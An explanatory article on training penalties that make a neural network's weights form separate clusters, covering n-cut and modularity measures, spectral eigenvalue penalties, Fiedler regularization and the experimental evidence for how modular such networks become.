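# Training penalties that make a neural network's weights form separate clusters

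## Neural networks as weighted graphs, and how to measure their clusters

Clusterability training is a group of methods for training neural networks whose neurons form separate clusters, with strong weights within each cluster and weak weights between clusters. Researchers add to the training loss a penalty that grows with the amount of weight between clusters. They hope this will divide the network into parts that people can study, test or delete separately.

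A neural network is a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a number called its activation. It multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a fully connected network, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer.

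Training changes the weights in small steps so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. A regularizer is an extra term that depends on something other than the errors, usually the weights themselves. Training then minimizes

task loss + λ × penalty,

where λ, the penalty strength, sets how much the extra term counts. The most familiar regularizers penalize the sum of the absolute weights (L1) or of the squared weights (L2). They shrink weights wherever they happen to lie. Under a clustering penalty position matters, and a weight between two clusters costs more than an equally large weight inside one.

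Separable parts are useful mostly for practical reasons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine what they have learned. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) point out in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that single neurons are a poor unit for this work because a large network has too many of them and few mean anything on their own. In small networks that steer an agent around a grid, they also altered a module's weights before running the network to test whether that module handled movement along one axis.

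If an unwanted capability sat in one cluster, an engineer could also remove it by deleting that cluster. People already remove capabilities by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero, but according to *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026), earlier pruning studies do not establish when pruning spares the abilities one wants to keep. All these uses need the clusters to interact very little. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes this an explicit condition for interpreting modules in isolation.

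A network's weights may form separate clusters (structural modularity) without a division of labour between its parts (functional specialization), and the reverse may also be true. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons that language models use on 46 tasks. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that draw on the same brain network in humans, and distinct neurons for tasks that draw on different brain networks. This is evidence about function, but it doesn't show how much weight connects those sets of neurons, which is what the measures in the rest of this section are for.

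### The weight graph

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Filan and colleagues turn a fully connected network into a graph by making every neuron a point, including the input pixels and the output scores. They link only neurons in adjacent layers, and the strength of each link is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. The links have no direction or sign, so a weight of −3, through which one neuron suppresses another, counts the same as a weight of 3. The graph leaves out biases, and anyone can build it from the saved weights without running the network on any input.

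Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, need another convention because they reuse the same few weights at every position in the image. Each layer produces a stack of channels, which are maps of where some pattern occurs. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects each channel to each channel of the next layer. In the graph, the channels are the points, and the strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in their grid. Filan and colleagues got much the same results when they used the square root of the summed squares instead. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) build their graphs the same way in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. Both groups also correct for batch normalization, a step between layers that rescales each channel, so that a link reflects the weight the network effectively applies.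 Both leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Transformers, the architecture of language models, mix several kinds of weight matrix and need their own conventions.

Four neurons are enough to show the measures at work. Take two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d, with these weights:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 3 |

The heavy weights pair a with c and b with d. If the two 1s were 0, the matrix would be block-diagonal, meaning zero everywhere outside blocks along the diagonal. The network would then consist of two smaller networks with nothing passing between them. Real weight matrices rarely look like this as saved, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, so the question is whether any ordering makes the matrix block-diagonal, or nearly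 so. For a part to run through several layers, the output neurons of its block in one layer must be the input neurons of its block in the next.

### Normalized cut

The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its links. In the example, every neuron has degree 3 + 1 = 4. The volume of a cluster is the sum of its members' degrees, which is 8 for both {a, c} and {b, d}. A link inside the cluster adds its strength to the volume twice, once from each end, and a link that leaves the cluster adds its strength once.

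The normalized cut, or n-cut, takes the link weight that leaves each cluster, divides it by the cluster's volume, and adds up the results:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the cluster ÷ volume of the cluster).

The links ad and bc, with a combined weight of 2, connect {a, c} to {b, d}, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If the groups are instead {a, d} and {b, c}, the two heavy links run between them, and the n-cut is 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated, and zero means that no links run between them. (Some definitions include a factor of one half.) *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' study, points out that multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the n-cut. A network therefore cannot look more clustered merely because training has shrunk all its weights in proportion.

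The n-cut divides by volume because minimizing the cut weight alone often just separates one point from all the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) warns in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Suppose the example had a third input, e, whose only link is a weight of 0.5 to c. Cutting off e alone would sever a weight of 0.5, and separating {a, c, e} from {b, d} would sever 2, so the minimum cut isolates e. The n-cut is lower for the second split, at 2/9 + 2/8, or about 0.47. For e alone it is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/16.5, or about 1.03, because e's only link leaves its cluster.

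The n-cut is easier to judge when converted to a probability. Each link has two ends, one at each neuron it connects. If we pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick one of its link ends with a chance proportional to the link's weight, the probability that the link leads out of the cluster is n-cut/k. For the clusters {a, c} and {b, d}, this is 0.5/2, or one in four.

The same interpretation gives the n-cut to expect from random clusters. If the neurons of a large network are randomly assigned to k clusters of similar volume, a link stays within its cluster with probability about 1/k and leaves it with probability about (k − 1)/k. Summing the probability of leaving over all k clusters gives an n-cut of about k − 1. For the 12 clusters Filan and colleagues used, this is about 11.

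### Modularity Q

Network scientists more often use another measure. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, objects to counting the links between groups at all. What matters, on his account, is whether there are fewer of them than one would expect by chance, given how many links each point has. His modularity Q compares the links inside groups with that expectation. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives a form that is easy to compute by hand, one cluster at a time, and the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) extends Q to links of different strengths:

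Q = Σ [share of all link weight inside the cluster − (cluster's share of total volume)²].

The total link weight in the example is 8 and the total volume is 16. The cluster {a, c} contains a link of weight 3, so it contributes 3/8 − (8/16)² = 0.125. The cluster {b, d} contributes the same amount, so Q is 0.25. For the other pairing, Q is −0.25 because the clusters contain less link weight than expected by chance.

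When all k clusters have the same volume, the two measures carry the same information, since Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k. With an n-cut of 0.5 and k = 2, this again gives Q = 0.25. The formula doesn't hold when the clusters differ in volume, but the n-cut is still equivalent to a version of Q that divides each cluster's contribution by its volume. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) explains this result, which is due to Yu and Ding. In practice, minimizing the n-cut requires fixing k in advance, because putting the whole network in one cluster gives an n-cut of zero, the lowest possible value. Q is also zero for the undivided network, but that is a poor score for Q, so Q can be used to choose the number of clusters as well.

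Q fits layered networks badly in one respect, because its chance baseline allows any two points to link. In the example, the expected link between a and b is 4 × 4/16 = 1, although both are inputs and no weight could join them. Soligo and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for maximizing Q, to their networks. It returned clusters that spanned too few layers, and it did worst around the inputs, each of which feeds many neurons. They had to leave the inputs out of the first pass, assign them afterwards, and then merge clusters.

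Instead of Q, Golechha and colleagues use a simpler measure, the clusterability score C, which is the share of a matrix's total squared weight that lies inside clusters. In the example, C is 18/20 = 0.9 for the good pairing. For k equal clusters chosen at random, C is about 1/k.

### Finding the clusters

Each of these measures scores a given division into clusters but doesn't provide a way to find a good one. Trying every division is impractical for all but very small networks. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

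Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. It first gives each neuron a number rather than a cluster, chosen so that strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. To do this, it multiplies each link's weight by the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, and minimizes the sum over all links. A side condition rules out the trivial answer in which every neuron gets the same number. In the four-neuron network, the sum is smallest when a and c get +1 and b and d get −1. The two heavy links then contribute 0 and the two light ones contribute 4 each, for a total of 8. The assignment that fits the other pairing gives 24. Dividing the two sums by the total volume, 16, gives the two n-cuts, 0.5 and 1.5.

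To find more clusters, the algorithm computes several such sets of numbers. These are the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the weight graph. They give each neuron k coordinates, and a standard procedure called k-means groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The eigenvalues can also serve as a penalty.

Von Luxburg stresses that this shortcut is not guaranteed to find a division close to the best one. She describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs that could be halved by cutting two links, but a simpler variant of the algorithm always cuts them lengthwise, through a number of links that grows with the ladder. A published n-cut is therefore an upper limit on the lowest possible n-cut, since the algorithm may have missed a better division. On their largest networks, Filan and colleagues found the clustering so unstable that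 they raised the number of random starts for k-means from 10 to 100.

### Comparison with shuffled weights

A network can have a low n-cut just because most of its weights are close to zero. The few large weights will then leave some groups of neurons nearly disconnected from the rest, wherever those weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, which is how much lower the n-cut is than that of copies of the same network with shuffled weights.

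To test whether a trained network is more clustered than the same weights in a random arrangement, the researchers randomly permuted the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps each layer's weights but destroys their arrangement. For convolutional networks, they permuted the links between channels. They made 50 shuffled copies of each network, ran spectral clustering on every copy, and counted how many were at least as well separated as the original. If none were, the p-value is about 0.02. For pruned networks, they also ran a stricter test that shuffled only the non-zero weights, which preserves the pattern of surviving links. The trained networks they show had lower n-cuts (better-separated clusters) than those copies too, so the pattern of links alone does not explain the result.

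The four-neuron network fails the test. Its matrix contains two 3s and two 1s, which can be arranged in six ways. In two of them the 3s lie on a diagonal, and the best division into two clusters has an n-cut of 0.5. In the other four the 3s share a row or a column, and the best n-cut is 16/15, about 1.07. A third of all shuffles therefore do as well as the original, so its arrangement could easily be due to chance. The network is still well separated in the absolute sense.

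### How clustered ordinary networks are

Filan and colleagues' 2021 measurements are still the main ones for networks trained without a clustering penalty. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). At initialization, with random weights, the n-cut for 12 clusters was between 10.2 and 10.4. This is below the 11 expected from a random division because the algorithm searches for divisions with a low n-cut, and some exist even in random weights. The table shows some of their results after training. Dropout means switching off random neurons during training, and pruning here removes 90% of the weights. The MNIST rows are averages over five networks.

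| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Chance that a link end leaves its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 76% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 89% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
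| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

In the first row, all five networks are more clustered than all of their shuffled copies, by about four standard deviations, so training does arrange the weights in a way that chance would not. But this lowers the chance that a link end leaves its cluster by only about one percentage point, and five out of six link ends still lead out of their cluster. The 2020 version of the study called its pruned networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems to describe most of the table well.

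The L1 row shows why both comparisons are needed. By its n-cut the network is more clustered than one trained without the penalty. Yet its shuffled copies reach 6.50, so the trained arrangement is a good deal less clustered than the same weights would be if scattered at random. Inception-V3, a large image classifier, is a different case. Its designers built it out of parallel branches, and shuffling inside layers leaves the branches in place, so the copies score nearly as well as the original. Almost all of its separation comes from the design. (It still beat 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.)

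Dropout helped more than one might expect, given that it encourages each neuron to spread its weight over many others in case some are dropped. Lange et al. also found in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other kinds of weight regularization had smaller effects.

The number of clusters, k, also matters a good deal. With k = 2, pruned MLPs had n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33, far below the chance level of 1, but their shuffled copies had the same n-cuts, and none of the networks passed the test. With 4, 7 and 10 clusters, nearly all of them passed. This is probably because dividing a layered network into early and late layers always gives a low n-cut. For example, suppose a network has five weight matrices of equal total weight, with the first three layers of neurons in one cluster and the last three in the other. Only the middle matrix connects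 the two clusters, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 whatever the individual weights are. Such a division is of no use for finding parts that work side by side.

Filan and colleagues also investigated the source of this small effect. Networks that trained on random images with random labels, and failed to learn them, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. When the set of random images was small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized it, and each was more clustered than every one of its shuffled copies. So the clustering comes with learning, rather than from weight updates alone. The effect is stronger when the task divides easily into parts. In one experiment, each picture showed two digits side by side and the network had to give their sum modulo 10, so it could process the halves separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks had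 an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04.

Golechha and colleagues more recently measured the score C on single weight matrices, where cuts across depth cannot arise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a version of spectral clustering found two clusters with a C of about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.601 with two clusters, 0.240 with four and 0.120 with eight, against chance levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The division into four or eight clusters was therefore no better than chance. The algorithm does not maximize C directly, so somewhat better divisions may exist, but Golechha and colleagues reasonably conclude that the clusters are highly enmeshed.

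Ordinary training can miss a modular solution even when the task is completely modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Four separate channels would have solved the task perfectly, but the trained network mixed the inputs in its early layers and unmixed them later. Such solutions vastly outnumber modular ones, and the loss does not distinguish between the two kinds.

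According to Qian and colleagues' analysis, an L2 penalty does not help either. Rotating a layer's activations mixes the channels but leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the penalty does not discourage mixing. Separate channels emerged when they added noise that grew with each neuron's activation, and also when they replaced the noise with a penalty on the product of a neuron's activity and its squared outgoing weights. Stronger noise produced cleaner channels but increased the error on the task.

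## Penalizing the eigenvalues of the weight graph

Ordinary training leaves most networks only slightly clustered. Adding the n-cut to the training loss could increase the clustering, but this is impractical because an n-cut is defined for a particular division of the neurons, and the best division isn't known in advance. Training would have to search for it again after every step, because the weights change. Even a small network with 251 neurons, like the one in the main experiment below, can be split in two in 2²⁵⁰ ways.

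Minimizing the n-cut is NP-hard. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (2014) credits Papadimitriou with a proof that this holds even when the graph is a regular grid. Von Luxburg notes that finding a balanced cut within a constant factor of the best one can also be NP-hard, so settling for a nearly optimal division doesn't always help.

Filan and colleagues therefore penalized the small eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, which they could compute. Spectral clustering uses these same eigenvalues to find clusters in a trained network.

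### From the n-cut to eigenvalues

Let A be the matrix of link strengths, D the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees, and L = D − A the graph Laplacian. If each neuron i gets a number fᵢ, then

fᵀLf = Σ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over all links.

Now describe a cluster by such a list of numbers, called an indicator. Each neuron in the cluster gets 1/√(volume of the cluster), and every other neuron gets 0. A link with both ends inside the cluster, or both ends outside it, contributes nothing to the sum. A link that leaves the cluster contributes its strength divided by the volume. The sum for this indicator h is therefore

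hᵀLh = weight leaving the cluster ÷ volume of the cluster,

which is the cluster's term in the n-cut. With the k indicators side by side as the columns of a matrix H, the whole n-cut is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of HᵀLH. The columns also satisfy HᵀDH = I, where I is the identity matrix. This prevents them from all being zero or all being the same.

The formulation so far is exact, but it is hard to solve because each column of H can contain only zero and a single nonzero value. The spectral relaxation drops this condition and allows any real numbers, as long as HᵀDH = I still holds. Substituting T = D^(1/2)H then gives the standard linear algebra problem of minimizing the trace of TᵀL_sym T subject to TᵀT = I. Here L_sym = I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2) is the normalized Laplacian. The minimum is the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues of L_sym, and it is reached when the columns of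 T are the corresponding eigenvectors.

Most authors write λ for these eigenvalues, but λ already stands for the penalty strength here, so let them be μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃ and so on. The smallest, μ₁, is always 0. Because the true indicators are among the matrices that the relaxed problem allows,

μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₖ ≤ n-cut of any division into k clusters.

The eigenvalues thus limit the lowest possible n-cut from below.

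In the four-neuron network every degree is 4, so L_sym is I − A/4. It has four eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | a | b | c | d | What the signs separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | + | + | + | nothing |
| 0.5 | + | − | + | − | {a, c} from {b, d} |
| 1.5 | + | − | − | + | {a, d} from {b, c} |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | inputs from hidden neurons |

For two clusters, the bound is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the n-cut of {a, c} and {b, d}. For three clusters, the bound is 2, but the best division, which keeps one heavily linked pair together and leaves the other two neurons on their own, has an n-cut of 2.25. Such gaps are normal. According to *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018), the relaxed solution doesn't usually give exact cluster membership unless the graph already consists of k disconnected parts.

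### What a small eigenvalue guarantees

Lowering a lower bound on the n-cut doesn't necessarily lower the n-cut, so penalizing eigenvalues makes sense only if small eigenvalues imply that a good division exists.

If fᵀLf = 0, f must have the same value at both ends of every link, so it is constant on each connected part of the graph. The number of independent choices for such an f equals the number of connected parts. A graph with k zero eigenvalues therefore has k parts with no weight between them.

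The Cheeger inequalities extend this to eigenvalues that are merely small. For a group of neurons S, let φ(S) be the weight leaving S divided by the volume of S. Choose k groups that don't overlap, take the largest φ among them, and let ρ(k) be the smallest value that this maximum can have. Then

μ₂/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2μ₂).

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved the version for any number of groups:

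μₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C k² √μₖ,

where C is a constant that is the same for every graph. The k groups need not include every neuron. If they must, the factor k² becomes k³. Filan and colleagues cite this theorem as their reason for expecting that a penalty on the kth eigenvalue will produce a low n-cut for k clusters.

For the four-neuron network, μ₂ = 0.5 puts ρ(2) between 0.25 and 1, and the true value is 0.25. The range is wide even for much smaller eigenvalues. With μ₂ = 0.01, the larger of the two leaks could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Above μ₂ = 0.5, the upper limit is useless because no group can leak more than 100% of its volume. With more clusters, the factor k² widens the range further.

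*Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (2013) shows that μₖ approximates ρ(k) better when there is a large gap between μₖ and a later eigenvalue. Qian and colleagues used such a gap to count modules in trained networks. A layer with four separate channels should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. Ordinary networks are far from this pattern because most link ends lead out of their cluster. The penalty is a reasonable heuristic for these networks, but only measurement can show whether it works.

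The eigenvalues also don't determine which division of the network ends up with relatively little weight crossing it. Suppose a network has five layers of neurons, including inputs and outputs, that all its weight matrices have the same total weight, and that within each matrix all weights are equal. This network has no side-by-side clusters, yet μ₂ is 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29. Its eigenvector depends only on depth and separates early layers from late ones. All the later eigenvalues are 1 or more. In a network of this depth, μ₂ may largely reflect the layering, which makes μ₃ and μ₄ better targets for producing parts that work side by side.

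### From the eigenvalue to the weights

To train on an eigenvalue, one needs to know how it changes when a single weight changes. Filan and colleagues compute this as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and put the results into A.
2. Add up each row of A to get the degrees, and form L_sym.
3. Compute the eigenvalue μ and its eigenvector u, scaled to length 1.
4. Use uuᵀ as the derivative of μ with respect to L_sym. A small change ε in the entry at row i and column j changes μ by ε uᵢuⱼ.
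5. Pass this derivative back through L_sym and the degrees to each link strength, then multiply by the sign of the weight.

Steps 4 and 5 combine into one formula. If fᵢ = uᵢ/√dᵢ, where dᵢ is the degree of neuron i, then raising the strength of the link between i and j by a small amount changes μ at the rate

(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − μ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²).

The first term is large when the two neurons lie on opposite sides of the division. The second is a credit, which arises because every link adds to the volume of its cluster. (The derivation printed in the paper's appendix gives the terms that come from the degrees half their correct size, so anyone who reimplements the penalty should derive them afresh.)

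For μ₂ in the four-neuron network, f is 1/4 for a and c and −1/4 for b and d. The rate is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 for the light links ad and bc, and −0.0625 for the heavy links ac and bd. A training step on this penalty therefore shrinks the light links and strengthens the heavy ones. An L1 penalty would shrink all four at the same rate.

Nobody has to decide beforehand which neuron belongs to which cluster. At each step, the eigenvectors give the relaxed division of the current weights that has the lowest n-cut, and the gradient lowers that n-cut further. Filan and colleagues also rescale the weights after every step, to stop the network from lowering its n-cut without really changing what it computes.

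### Tied eigenvalues and computing time

The derivative uuᵀ exists only if μ differs from all the other eigenvalues. If all four weights in the small example were 2, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1 and 2. Both ways of pairing inputs with hidden neurons would be equally good, and the eigenvector for μ₂ could be any mixture of the two. If links ac and bd have strength x and links ad and bc have strength y, μ₂ is 2y/(x + y) when y is smaller and 2x/(x + y) when x is smaller. The two slopes meet in a ridge at x = y, and even a tiny difference between the weights determines which side training descends.

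Tam and Dunson (2020) also penalize an eigenvalue in *Fiedler Regularization*, and they argue that ties between eigenvalues hardly ever occur in practice because random initial weights break the symmetries that cause them. This is convincing for the start of training, but a successful penalty drives several eigenvalues towards zero together. When two of them are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can sharply change the directions of their eigenvectors. Penalizing the sum of the eigenvalues mostly avoids this problem, because μ₂ + μ₃ + μ₄ has a well-defined gradient even if the three are equal, as long as μ₅ is larger.

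Computing time is the more familiar objection. Standard methods for finding all the eigenvalues of a graph with n points take time proportional to n³. Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on a network with 251 neurons. A full computation for their usual MNIST networks, which had 1,818, takes roughly 380 times as long. They said they chose a small network because of the computing time, but acknowledged in a footnote that most of that time was due to a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The size of their test is therefore weak evidence about how far the method can scale.

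The penalty also needs only a few eigenvectors, which iterative methods can find without computing the rest. *Neural Acceleration for Graph Partitioning* (2026) trains a small neural network to approximate the eigenvector for μ₂. This ran 4.5 times faster than iterative solvers. The resulting divisions were within a factor of 1.56 of those from spectral partitioning, or 1.03 after a refinement step.

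### Filan and colleagues' experiment

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. Ten networks had no penalty, and ten had a penalty of strength 0.1 on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. They trained each network for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then gradually pruned 90% of its weights over 10 more. They measured every network before and after pruning, using 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies as in their other experiments. The figures are averages over ten networks.

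| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks better than all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut by about 1.1, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell by 1.9. The penalized networks ended up less clustered than the same weights in random order, by more than three standard deviations of the shuffled values. As with the L1 penalty, the n-cut evidently fell because the weights became more uneven, not because they were better arranged.

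The pruned networks are better evidence. Their n-cut was lower than that of their shuffled copies by 0.32 on average without the penalty and by 0.80 with it. The penalty lowered their n-cut by 1.60 in total, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies also fell by 1.12, so only the remaining 0.48 comes from a better arrangement of the weights. The number of networks that had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies rose from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10. This is not persuasive on its own, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

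Even with the penalty, the clusters are far from separate enough to study or delete individually. An n-cut of 5.51 for 12 clusters means that a link starting in one cluster has a 46% probability of ending in another, down from 59% without the penalty.

Filan and colleagues report that "little accuracy is lost" and that the penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but neither claim holds for the whole table. Before pruning, accuracy didn't suffer, but relative clusterability got worse. After pruning, relative clusterability improved, but test accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, which raised the error rate by more than half, from 6.6% to 10.4%. Accuracy on the training images fell by about as much (from 93.0% to 88.8%), so the network had become worse at fitting the task rather than at generalizing from it.

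A larger network might lose less accuracy. Pruning left about 1,200 of this one's roughly 12,000 weights and by itself lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Filan and colleagues' wider networks lost no accuracy when pruned. But they report no test of the eigenvalue penalty on those networks, and they report only one penalty strength on the small ones, so readers can't tell how much accuracy would fall with each further drop in n-cut.

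The choice of 12 clusters is also awkward, because the penalty covered only the eigenvalues that matter for dividing the network into up to four clusters. Even if it had worked perfectly and cut the network into four disconnected parts of equal volume with no structure inside them, 12 clusters would divide each part into three. About two thirds of the links would then run between clusters, and the n-cut would be around 8. The n-cut for four clusters would have been a fairer test, but Filan and colleagues don't give it for these networks.

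Filan and colleagues report that they failed to make convolutional networks more clusterable, either by using the penalty or by starting training from clustered weights.

### Fiedler regularization

Tam and Dunson instead wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples. They suspected that too many connections encourage neurons to depend on one another. Their penalty is the second-smallest eigenvalue alone, known as the Fiedler value or algebraic connectivity. They compute it from the unnormalized Laplacian L = D − A instead of L_sym.

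Their main contribution for present purposes is a cheap way to compute the penalty. The Fiedler value is the minimum of uᵀLu over all vectors u of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. Any such vector therefore gives an upper bound on it, and the eigenvector from a slightly earlier stage of training gives a close one. Tam and Dunson compute u exactly at the start, keep it fixed for perhaps 100 steps, and then compute it again. In between, the penalty is

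Σ |wᵢⱼ| (uᵢ − uⱼ)², summed over all links.

This is an L1 penalty with a separate coefficient for each weight. The coefficient is near zero for links between neurons with similar values of u and large for links across the division. The time per step grows with the number of links, and Tam and Dunson found that training was only slightly slower than with L1 or dropout.

Unlike the penalty on L_sym, this one never rewards a stronger link, because none of the coefficients in its weighted L1 form are negative. Tam and Dunson's published formula for the exact gradient, −uᵢuⱼ, can be negative, but it leaves out the effect of a weight on the degrees. The weighted L1 form includes that effect and is the one their training algorithm uses. Scaling down all the network's weights also lowers the Fiedler value, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues of L_sym.

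Another drawback of the unnormalized Laplacian is that it corresponds to RatioCut, a measure that divides the weight leaving each group by the number of neurons in the group instead of by its volume. When the four-neuron network has the extra input e, with its single link of 0.5 to c, the n-cut favours the useful division, {a, c, e} and {b, d}. RatioCut is lower for cutting off e alone, at 0.5/1 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, against 2/3 + 2/2 = 1.67. The Fiedler penalty is likewise concentrated on e's link, at about 0.95 per unit of weight, compared with less than 0.05 for every other link. In a real network, much of its effect could be to detach neurons that were barely connected anyway, such as inputs for the blank corners of an image. Tam and Dunson mention that the penalty could instead be based on the normalized Laplacian, and so on the n-cut.

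They compared their penalty with three standard regularizers on MLPs with hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained for ten epochs. The figures are medians of five runs.

| Regularizer | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90.32% | 90.25% | 28.52% | 28.88% |
| Weight decay | 95.12% | 94.98% | 52.93% | 50.55% |
| Dropout | 94.52% | 94.50% | 46.61% | 44.63% |
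| Fiedler | 96.54% | 96.10% | 57.99% | 52.26% |

The Fiedler penalty has the best test accuracy on both datasets. It also has the best training accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the largest gap between training and test accuracy, which is odd for a method meant to prevent overfitting. Perhaps it restrained the network least, and the other methods were too strong for such a short training run. Testing a network without any regularizer would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one. On a third dataset, where the task was to classify tumours from gene activity in 800 patients, L1 scored 94.5% and the Fiedler penalty 90.6%. The standard deviations were 12 and 21 points, so the difference is little evidence that L1 is better.

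Tam and Dunson tracked the Fiedler value during training. It tended to rise in networks without a regularizer and fell gradually under their penalty. Under L1 it often fell so fast that the network became disconnected early on. They note that their method often needed a stronger penalty or longer training before weights became sparse. They didn't compute an n-cut or examine which groups of neurons had separated, so their experiments show that the penalty makes a network less connected, but not whether it produces clusters of a useful size.

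*Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks* (Tam and Dunson, 2023), the follow-up, reports the same experiments and adds theory. It bounds the difference between training and test error for networks with the penalty, and notes that the Fiedler value is a concave function of the sizes of the weights. Concave penalties penalize small weights relatively more than large ones, so they shrink the important weights less than L1 does. None of this bears directly on clustering, but the paper also judges that recomputing the eigenvector at every step would take too much computation for all but the smallest networks, which is more useful here. Updating the eigenvectors only occasionally should work for the normalized penalty too and would make it practical on larger networks, but neither group reports trying the combination.

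### N-cut losses without eigenvectors

Newer clustering methods train on the n-cut without using eigenvectors. In *GAP* (2019), a neural network gives each point of a graph a probability of belonging to each cluster. The loss combines an expected n-cut, computed from these probabilities, with a term that keeps the clusters balanced. *Neural Normalized Cut* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the trace formula above. It also replaces the all-or-nothing indicators with soft memberships, which are never negative and sum to 1 for each point. The condition HᵀDH = I becomes a second penalty, so the memberships may violate it slightly. He, Zhang and colleagues object that the spectral relaxation produces eigenvectors with negative entries, which make poor memberships. A separate k-means step must then turn the eigenvectors into clusters, and the result is not optimal for the original problem.

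A loss of this kind would have several advantages over an eigenvalue penalty when applied to a weight graph. The computation per step would grow with the number of links times the number of clusters, and tied eigenvalues would no longer cause problems. Each neuron would have a provisional cluster throughout training. As the memberships approached 0 or 1, the loss would approach the n-cut of an actual division, whereas the sum of eigenvalues is only a lower bound on the n-cut.

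Learned memberships can get stuck in a poor division, whereas the eigenvectors solve their relaxed problem exactly at every step. A low soft n-cut would also need to be checked against hard clusters. *Relational Compression* (2026) points out that the soft version divides by an average volume, so it generally differs from the average n-cut of clusters drawn at random according to the memberships.

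He et al. group data points such as images, and GAP partitions graphs in general. Nobody appears to have used either method to penalize a neural network's weights during training.

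## Penalizing weights that cross between fixed clusters

An eigenvalue penalty requires dividing the network again whenever the weights change. If researchers assign each neuron to a cluster before training, this step is unnecessary, and a penalty can simply add up the weight that crosses between clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use the score C in this way in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of their study of cross-cluster modularity.

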